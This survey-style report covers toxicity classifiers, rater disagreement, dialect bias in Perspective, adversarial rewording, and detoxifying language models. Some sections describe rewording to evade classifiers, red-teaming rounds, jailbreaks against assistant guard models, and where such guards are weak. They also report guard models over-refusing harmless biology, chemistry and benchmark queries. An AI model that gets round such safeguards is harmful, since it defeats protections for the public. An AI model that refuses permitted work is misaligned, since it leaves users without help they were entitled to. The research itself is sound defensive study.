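The paper's abstract presents the results for anti-Black posts and for the dialect side by side, but the link with racist beliefs is much stronger for the anti-Black posts. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in how racist people found the anti-Black posts, and less than 1% for the dialect posts. None of the beliefs or identities the researchers measured was reliably linked to how offensive people found the dialect.

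In a second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling work, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained slurs or swearing. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters judged each post. This time conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. The effect of politics on ratings of racism was more than twice as large for posts containing "n*gga" as for dialect posts in general (0.47 against 0.21), which suggests that much of the disagreement was about that word.

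Black and white raters did not reliably differ in how they rated the dialect in either study. This complicates Zhou and colleagues' advice to hire speakers of African American English as raters, since hiring Black raters may not be enough. It doesn't refute the advice, because the researchers recorded raters' race but not whether they spoke the dialect.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. They conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate anti-Black toxicity much as the high scorers do. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the correlations narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Also, if low scorers called nearly all the posts racist, their ratings would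 have varied too little for any classifier to correlate strongly with them.

### Disagreement about chatbots

People disagree about chatbots' replies too. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 350 conversations in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. 123 Americans judged the last reply in each conversation. The researchers discarded the work of 19 raters, some of whom had rushed or given every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgements of each reply. A second set has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 judgements of each from people in the United States and India.

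Besides toxicity, "unsafe" covered physical harm, bias, misinformation, political opinions and the endorsement of brands. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict people's answers, reproduces one item from the larger set. In it, a user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether that reply was unsafe for any reason. Two people can answer such a broad question differently because they are thinking about different risks.

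Even an unusually large pool of raters gives little information about combinations of traits. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race and ethnicity affected safety ratings only in combination with something else, such as gender or how severe the harm was. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a conversation as unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. A developer who checked the effect of race alone would have missed this. But the 350-conversation set has fewer than eight raters, on average, for each of its 12 planned combinations of age and ethnic group, so one or two unusual people could change the result. The paper recommends that developers who can't afford more ratings have more people judge fewer conversations.

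### What accuracy leaves out

Toxicity classifiers do well on standard tests partly because the tests discard the votes of raters in the minority. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues recalculated accuracy by comparing a classifier with each rater's own opinion. They first had to separate raters' opinions from their mistakes, because people sometimes rate the same comment differently when they see it again.

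They defined a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged a comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let *f* be the chance that a single rating differs from the primary label. Two ratings of a comment by the same person disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, so the share of repeated ratings that disagree is

*r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

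Jigsaw's Civil Comments data included 100,696 repeat ratings, so the researchers could measure *r* directly. They grouped comments by how evenly raters split and calculated *f* for each group. When 55% to 60% of raters called a comment toxic, individual raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f* was 0.176.

They then used *f* to estimate how opinion would divide if nobody made slips. If *p* is the share of raters who called a comment toxic, the corrected share is

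*p*\* = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*).

For a comment with six "toxic" votes out of ten, correcting for slips gives (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65. The majority is now slightly larger, but about a third of the raters still disagree with it. Finally, the researchers drew ten corrected labels at random for each comment and compared the classifier's output with all ten.

| Classifier | Compared with | AUC | Precision | Recall |
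|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model | Majority label | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model | Individual opinions, slips removed | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Individual opinions, slips removed | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |
| Perfect predictor of the majority | Individual ratings, slips included | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |

A classifier that always matched the majority would therefore get an AUC of only 0.734 when judged against individual raters. Its recall of 0.494 means that about half of the "toxic" opinions were about comments the majority had called harmless. Raters' slips explain little of this, since removing them raised the AUC only from 0.697 to 0.734. With the same method applied to photographs of everyday things such as cars and cats, a perfect predictor of the majority still agreed with individuals 91% of the time.

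The exact figures are less certain than the general result. Another way of estimating slips put the perfect predictor's AUC at 0.806. The researchers also checked their method on comments that some people had rated at least three times. It closed only 36% of the gap between the ordinary AUC and one based on those people's most frequent answers. The 0.734 figure is also not a strict ceiling, because it describes a classifier that can answer only yes or no. A classifier that scored comments by the share of people who objected could rank them better, though a site would still have to turn each score into a single decision.

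Collecting more ratings wouldn't eliminate the minority view. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites earlier research in which the level of disagreement usually stayed the same as each item received more ratings. More ratings give a better estimate of how people are divided, but that estimate is useful only if the developer keeps it.

A model can at least learn to be less certain about disputed comments. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward a language model when its stated confidence in a label matches the share of raters who chose it, so the ideal confidence for a 60–40 split is 0.6. They report less overconfidence on disputed texts and no loss of accuracy in predicting the majority label. But their datasets have only three to six raters per text, so the shares are rough estimates. A moderator also can't tell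 from a confidence of 0.6 who disagreed or why.

### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Whether disagreement is a fault in the data depends on what the developer asked raters to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a descriptive approach, in which raters give their own view, from a prescriptive one, in which they apply a rule someone else wrote. A descriptive dataset works like an opinion survey. Under the prescriptive approach, raters should follow the rule even if they think it is too strict.

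The researchers randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets from the Davidson data as hateful or not. They calculated both simple agreement and Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
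| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, and disagreements within each group tended to be about the same tweets. The raters given the definition probably read it and then relied on their own judgement.

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity was about as short, and the version addressed to "you" also invited a personal answer. Perspective's labels were therefore probably closer to a survey of the raters' own opinions than to a standard applied consistently. But Jigsaw didn't recruit raters to represent any particular public, as a survey would. Röttger and colleagues call such mixed data "an undesirable middle ground".

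Descriptive data is good for finding which comments divide people, estimating how many users would accept a decision, and training models without discarding dissenting votes. But representing a population properly may take dozens or even hundreds of raters for each comment, all from that population. Because no answer is officially right, it is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from careless work.

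Prescriptive data suits a platform that already has a policy and wants software to apply it consistently. If two raters disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the platform can fix either. If the platform publishes its guidelines, outsiders can also read them and object.

A kappa of 0.78 shows that the raters followed the guidelines, but the guidelines could still be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, a descriptive dataset would record that 80% of group B found the comment toxic. A prescriptive dataset would record only whether the comment broke the rule, so group B could affect the label only by influencing whoever wrote the rule.

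### Four reasons why raters disagree

A majority vote treats every disagreement in the same way, although the causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply | Better training and checks |
| Ambiguous text | A comment could be sarcastic or sincere | More context, or a label that records both readings |
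| Unclear rule | A policy leaves open whether changing the subject is a safe response | A more precise policy |
| Different values | Raters understand the comment and the rule but disagree about whether the rule should forbid it | A decision about whose view should prevail |

Repeat ratings can identify only some errors. A rater who misunderstands the task will misunderstand it again next time, so Gordon and colleagues' method would count the mistake as a stable opinion.

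Ambiguity remains even when raters can see the conversation. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed native speakers of six languages Reddit comments in their original threads and asked what each comment implied. The researchers found that many apparent disagreements were different but defensible readings. The native speakers labelled just under 3,000 comments for testing models. GPT-4o labelled another 125,000 for training, so the training data records only one model's reading of each comment.

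Developers could ask raters to explain their choices, but that takes time, and people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues instead try to infer each rater's unwritten policy from their labels in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026). They use language models to list features of each text, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. They then fit a simple model to find combinations of features that predict when a particular rater will answer "unsafe". To test the method, they told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another. The method recovered the difference from the labels alone.

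Applying the method to the 350 DICES conversations showed that some raters had answered "unsafe" whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as an error. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful remark, or asked a friendly follow-up question about it. The experts who provided the reference labels had called those replies safe, but the policy didn't cover them clearly.

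The first group may not have been entirely to blame. The rating screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but Aroyo and colleagues say several of the questions were about the whole conversation. Oesterling and colleagues also used ratings from all 123 raters, including the 19 whose work the dataset's creators had rejected, so carelessness may explain some of the patterns.

The researchers also found differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot eventually changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Millennials may care more about correcting falsehoods, which would be a difference in values. But the groups could equally have interpreted the policy differently, since it doesn't specify whether a chatbot has to correct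 falsehoods. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary between these explanations is blurred, since anyone who clarifies the policy has to choose between the two views. With only 350 conversations and many possible combinations of features, some differences between groups will also arise by chance.

### Do AI raters agree with each other?

Developers increasingly use language models as raters. They are cheaper than human raters, but their labels still conflict. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, two from OpenAI and three from the Qwen family, judge whether chatbot replies about drugs and weapons were safe. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the replies. Some of the conflict probably arose because the task was vague, since the models had no detailed policy to apply. The models were also old or small by the standards of late 2026.

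*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on one classification task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. The models, 165 crowdworkers and the three researchers all labelled the texts using the same written instructions.

All the AI raters except one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers considerably less often. The models tended to disagree with one another about the same texts that divided the researchers. Clearer instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement came from ambiguous texts and rules rather than from a weakness specific to AI.

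The evidence about values is much weaker. The human standard came from three Harvard doctoral students in political science, who probably have more in common with each other than with randomly chosen newspaper readers. The students did not discuss difficult cases with each other, which makes the comparison with the models fair, but GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was also one of the models tested. The tasks came from political science, where raters may have less personal stake in the answer than when they judge an insult to their own group.

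Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This should work well for ambiguous texts and unclear rules, but it could fail when people disagree about values, because models trained on similar data may have learned the same standard. If every model had learned group A's standard, they would all label the comment in the opening example "not toxic", and nobody would review it.

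## What happened when people reworded to avoid detection?

Abusers had good reason to try to fool classifiers, and it was easy. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies from 2017 and 2018 in which small changes of spelling or wording made classifiers miss abuse. One of those studies targeted Perspective in the year it launched. The changes lowered the scores of abusive comments that readers could still understand.

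The cause was much the same as with "gay". The classifiers had learned which strings of letters tend to appear in toxic comments, and many used a fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words. They split misspelled insults outside that vocabulary into fragments that had rarely appeared in toxic training examples.

Misspelling and rewording expose different weaknesses. A model that misses a misspelled insult may just have failed to recognise the word. Missing an insult made entirely of polite words is a more serious failure, because better spelling recognition wouldn't help.

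*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, a 2026 study of 700 examples of reworded COVID-19 misinformation, found that heavier rewording made the text harder to detect but also harder to understand. Seven language models stood in for human readers, so the trade-off may differ for people. Members of a group with its own code probably have less trouble understanding reworded text, because they already know what the words mean.

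### Reading characters instead of words

Jigsaw's original Wikipedia classifier had some protection against misspelling because it used short runs of characters. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) returned to that idea with a neural network that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters.

The model turns each byte into a list of numbers. At every position in the text, it forms blocks of one to four bytes and blends them using weights learned during training, so nobody has to choose a vocabulary in advance. An altered letter changes only the blocks around it. The model then shortens the sequence to save computing time and passes it to a standard neural network, which predicts toxicity.

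The researchers randomly replaced letters in Civil Comments posts with readable substitutes. Every model they tested got worse as they replaced more letters, but the byte-level model did best at every replacement rate. They then retrained two models on comments with 30% of the letters altered. The byte-level model's AUC recovered to 0.860, about what it had scored on ordinary text. The other, which had a fixed vocabulary, reached 0.845, about 0.02 below its score on ordinary text.

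All the substitutes came from a list the researchers had written, so the retrained model had already seen the kinds of disguise in the test, and a new kind might still have fooled it. Reading bytes also did little to help the model detect abuse that contains no suspicious words. On a test of subtle insults, the larger version of the model got an AUC of only 0.607 even after extra training, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

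Jigsaw deployed the larger version in December 2021 for ten new languages. English and the other languages Perspective already covered kept their existing models at that point.

### Recruiting people to beat the model

Another defence is to find a model's mistakes before abusers do. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier on the Wikipedia data and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would pass as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 such messages, retrained the model on them and had workers attack the new version. They did this three times, then had workers attack the model again with replies to a conversation.

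Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds with 20 trained writers, who produced about 41,000 texts. They asked for both hateful texts that the model would miss and harmless texts that it would label hateful. From the second round, half of the texts were small edits that reversed the correct label, such as changing the target of an attack from Black people to the local council. The original and edited texts share most of their words, so a model can't label both correctly from those words alone.

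| Round | Dinan and colleagues: average successes out of 5 | Vidgen and colleagues: texts the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 2.89 (replies in a conversation) | 27.7% |

The conversation made the model easier to beat because workers could imply something offensive without saying it outright.

The falling error rates in the last column are an unreliable measure of progress because the difficulty of the texts also changed. The writers became more skilled, which made the later rounds harder, but they got no feedback from the model when making the small edits, which probably made those texts easier for it. Testing successive models on the same texts is fairer. On test texts from round four, the models trained without data from round two had an average F1 of 0.61 across the hateful and harmless classes. Adding the round-two data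 raised it to 0.75, and another round of data raised it only to 0.76.

The edited pairs introduced in round two may explain the jump, but the team also gave writers a list of known weaknesses to exploit in that round. Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because HateCheck tests many of the weaknesses on that list.

Dinan and colleagues' method made the classifier flag too many harmless comments. Workers wrote only offensive messages, and the harmless examples came from ordinary small talk, so the training data contained plenty of subtle abuse but few harmless messages that resembled it. On the original Wikipedia test, recall rose from 82% to 86%, but precision fell from 85% to 71%. For every 100 offensive comments in the test, the final model caught about four more than the original but wrongly flagged about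 35 harmless comments instead of 14. Vidgen and colleagues trained their final model on difficult examples of both hateful and harmless text, and it correctly labeled 93% of HateCheck's harmless sentences as harmless.

Harder examples also brought back disagreement over labels. In round two, agreement among the people checking the labels was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha. It fell to 0.55 and then 0.52 after the team asked writers to base their texts on real hateful content, which produced more implicit hostility. Software and people both recognise obvious abuse easily, so writers who avoid it end up with text that people disagree about.

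### Why harmless users write in code

People who aren't abusing anyone also disguise their words. *Stronger Together* (2025) describes "algospeak", vocabulary that people use to avoid automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "dead" and "seggs" for "sex". Algospeak only has to get past the software, whereas a political dog whistle is coded language meant to win over one group without provoking another.

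*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed users about disguised versions of words for being gay, sex work, drugs and death. People need these words for ordinary conversation, but keyword moderation doesn't account for context. Someone describing a relative's suicide may use the same words as someone encouraging suicide. People also use coded language to discuss politics, and *Stronger Together* gives the example of "yt" for "white people" and describes users who avoid writing a public figure's name.

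Users who don't know exactly what a platform forbids have reason to avoid any word that might cause trouble. A warning like Coral's can help them learn which words those are. Harmless users who are wrongly flagged therefore learn to reword their comments to avoid detection, which is the same skill abusers need.

Coded words are hard to moderate because harmless people use them too. If a developer trains a classifier to treat a coded word as suspicious, it will flag these people and give them a reason to invent another. Harmful communities also invent new words when theirs are flagged. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) calls the problem "self-compounding" because each ban encourages new terms, and some users move to images and sounds that a text classifier can't process.

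Training a model to treat odd spelling as a sign of toxicity could also hurt people who write in dialect, whose spellings Perspective already sometimes scored as more toxic. Lees and colleagues tested their new model for bias against identity terms but not against African American English, so its effect on those writers is unclear.

### What it costs to guard an assistant

People reword requests to get past the safeguards on assistant models, a practice called jailbreaking. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses guard models to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. To build the first version, it wrote rules about what to allow, used them to generate artificial examples, and trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

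According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's earlier web page, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the increase in refusals came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. In that sample, it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

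The error rate can also be low on average but high for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs, starting with their own version of the older system.

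| Design | Share of real queries refused | Computing cost relative to the older system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe in the final design is a simple formula applied to numbers Claude already calculates while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. If the system refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would refuse about 110 times as many. As *Exstill* (2026) points out, the weakness is that the larger classifier checks only the exchanges the probe flags.

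Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for the older design, which would make the drop about a third, and the final design refuses slightly more than the two before it. The 0.05% also includes any justified refusals, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower. The saving in computing is much clearer, as Anthropic estimates that the new system adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

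OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select exchanges for its slower safety model to examine. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI began monitoring its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and that the company said this takes significant computing power.

### Refusing more to miss less

Guard models involve the same trade between false positives and false negatives as toxicity classifiers. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a request has probability *p* of being harmful, answering a harmful request does damage *m*, and refusing a harmless one does damage *r*. Refusing does less expected damage when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*r*, which means

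*p* > *r* / (*r* + *m*).

If refusing a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, the developer should refuse when the request is more likely than not to be harmful. If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times worse, the developer should refuse when the probability of harm is above about 0.1%. A newspaper can tolerate missing some rude comments, but a developer worried about biological weapons will accept many more false positives. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about the threshold because they disagree about how bad the damage would be.

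Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, and that this "safety margin" was much larger than in earlier launches. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. They sent flagged requests to a weaker model and told the user they had done so, which is less frustrating than a refusal.

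At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable to 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain many queries. If each query independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering the classifier, about 1% of 20-query sessions would trigger it. The new classifiers also covered many more topics.

As with chemistry questions, the average didn't show how much specialists were affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

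Biology users had a similar problem, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" caught harmful and risky research requests, but the announcement doesn't give the number it missed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from accepting more risk.

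Fable 5.1 followed in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% drop may be the same improvement as in August. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was more capable.

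Harmless users who keep triggering a guard model can learn to reword their requests, as TikTok users did, or switch to another assistant. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

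## What happened when the classifier filtered and graded language models?

Before developers built guard models, they used toxicity classifiers to remove high-scoring text from training data, steer language models away from high-scoring words during generation, and grade the finished output. In their review of 241 papers on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 that used its scores to evaluate language models and 29 that used them to filter training data. Another 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 50 used it for social science and 18 criticised it.

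### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The standard test of toxic output was *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with Perspective, and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a language model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts counted as toxic because they scored 0.5 or more even without the second half.

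Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt, each up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and Perspective scored them. Gehman and colleagues reported the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. Both figures describe a model's worst rather than typical behaviour.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the harmless ones. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 87% and 50%. Small risks add up over 25 attempts. If every harmless prompt were equally risky, a model that wrote toxic text only 2.6% of the time would reach 48%, because

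1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ ≈ 0.48.

Even a rate of 2.6% is high for a product. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model tested with the same prompts, warns that one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for many applications.

Gehman and colleagues then tried to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered the figure for harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. A method called PPLM, which uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations as it writes, lowered it to 17%. However, PPLM had fewer chances to fail, because the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per prompt. They did this because each continuation took 14 seconds to generate instead of 0.2.

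### Lower scores and what remained

A year later, DeepMind researchers examined more closely how these methods affected models in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They trained one model on a large collection of web text and three more on versions of that collection without the documents Perspective scored above a threshold. They tested each model on LAMBADA, which measures how well a model uses earlier parts of a passage to predict a word.

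| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 34.9% |

Only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or more, yet the strictest filter removed 78% of the collection. All three thresholds were far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments. Jigsaw's fix for identity terms helped mainly at high thresholds, so it gave little protection at such low ones.

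Filtering the output lowered the scores more than filtering the training data did. The researchers had the original model write up to four continuations and stop at the first one that a separate classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic. This cut the figures to 31% for toxic prompts and 5% for harmless ones. Adding the strictest training filter lowered them to 8% and 1%.

Human raters confirmed that the methods made the models less toxic. But after strong filtering or steering, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Some of these samples were tiny. When the researchers combined all their methods, only three continuations in the sample scored that high.

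A larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong when a model writes little toxic text, just as on a site where abuse is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If training cuts the toxic outputs from 1,000 in 10,000 to 50, the share of flags that are wrong rises from 9% to 69%. A developer who keeps lowering the score after that is mostly training the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

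Harmless text containing the word "gay" was at risk of being flagged. The word appeared in 4.1% of the original model's flagged continuations and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

Perspective's scores also differed between dialects, but raters' scores showed no reliable difference. Perspective scored the strictly filtered model as writing something toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Raters gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated only 100 continuations per dialect, so the comparison could have missed a small difference.

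### What the models lost

A model can also avoid toxic text about a group by becoming bad at writing about that group at all. Researchers check for this with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a passage. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

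Gehman and colleagues found that further training GPT-2 on non-toxic documents raised its perplexity on general web text only from 18.0 to 18.6. But an average like this can hide a large increase on a small part of the text. African American English, for example, made up just 0.07% of the documents in the collection Welbl and colleagues used.

Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised perplexity on every kind of text they tested, but raised it more for sentences about actresses than about actors, more for text about ethnic minorities than about European Americans, and more for African American English than for white-aligned English. Some of these gaps were new. The original model had predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, and it had done better on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans. Filtering hurt its predictions of sentences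 about Hispanic Americans the most.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from steering. They compared tweets in African American English with white-aligned versions of the same tweets, and also collected harmless tweets containing minority identity terms. Steering with PPLM multiplied GPT-2's perplexity by 2.1 on the harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms.

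Another method, GeDi, combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their white-aligned versions before steering, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting. That is an extreme case, and some of the general rise in perplexity came from applying methods trained on online comments to tweets.

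People noticed the damage too. Xu and colleagues gave each steered model the first half of a tweet and asked crowdworkers to compare its continuation with one from ordinary GPT-2. All the steered models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with prompts in white-aligned English. The comparison used just 50 prompts per dialect, but its results are consistent with the perplexity results.

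Filtering a language model's outputs can do harm without raising perplexity much. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts any given text with probability at least *ε*, it can raise the natural log of perplexity on a document of *n* tokens by at most −(ln *ε*)/*n*. If a filter rejects each 100-token passage about women 99% of the time, the model would hardly ever produce such a passage, but the log would rise by at most 0.046, which is an increase in perplexity of less than 5%. So a small rise in perplexity is only weak evidence that filtering did no damage, although a large rise is good evidence that it did.

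The cause was the training data and labels described in earlier sections. Gehman and colleagues had warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove text by African American authors. All these results come from long-outdated models that were not trained as assistants, so they show what the methods can do rather than how current assistants behave. Researchers were still comparing such methods in 2025, when *UniDetox* reported that text generated with GPT-2 XL could make three larger models less toxic.

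### One tool in every role

Using Perspective both to prepare a model and to grade it made some errors impossible to detect. Gehman and colleagues' experiment with further training worked as follows:

1. They scored web documents with Perspective and selected the lowest-scoring 2% as "non-toxic" training text.
2. They trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of these documents.
3. They used Perspective to select the test prompts and divide them into toxic and harmless.
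4. They used Perspective to score the retrained model's continuations.

If Perspective gives a high toxicity score to a harmless sentence about being gay, step 1 keeps that sentence out of the training text. The model then becomes less likely to write similar sentences, and step 4 counts the change as an improvement. The opposite error is just as hard to see, because a politely worded argument for expelling a minority may get a low score, stay in the training text, and get another low score when the model repeats it.

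Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's ratings with their own judgement. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs, so it was less reliable on the text it was grading. They also warned that Perspective's biases limited any conclusion about which steering method worked.

Welbl and colleagues partly avoided the circularity of filtering and grading with Perspective by using a different classifier to filter outputs. But they trained it on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, so it probably shared many of Perspective's errors. They filtered the training data with Perspective because it best matched the tool that would do the grading. This choice made sense for getting a low score, but it did little to show whether the score was right.

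Even Xu and colleagues used Perspective to choose the harmless tweets for their tests. This may have removed some of the tweets the steered models handled worst, in which case the true gap was larger than they reported.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's definition of toxicity "collapsed" into one system's threshold. This fairly describes the automatic test, but human ratings and perplexity did reveal many of the errors. The human ratings also showed that the reduction in toxicity was partly real. The circular test was most misleading once scores were already low and developers were competing to lower them further.

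### When Perspective changed

Grading with Perspective caused another problem, because Jigsaw, which runs it, kept retraining it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its counts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is a 46% drop.

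Many of the changes were clearly corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a sentence with a misspelled swear word rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Perspective had improved, but new scores were no longer comparable with old ones.

Researchers who tested a new steering method often copied the older methods' scores from earlier papers. Because newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, a new method could look better than an old one even if its output was no less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text from one method published only months earlier, its average highest score fell from 0.33 to 0.24.

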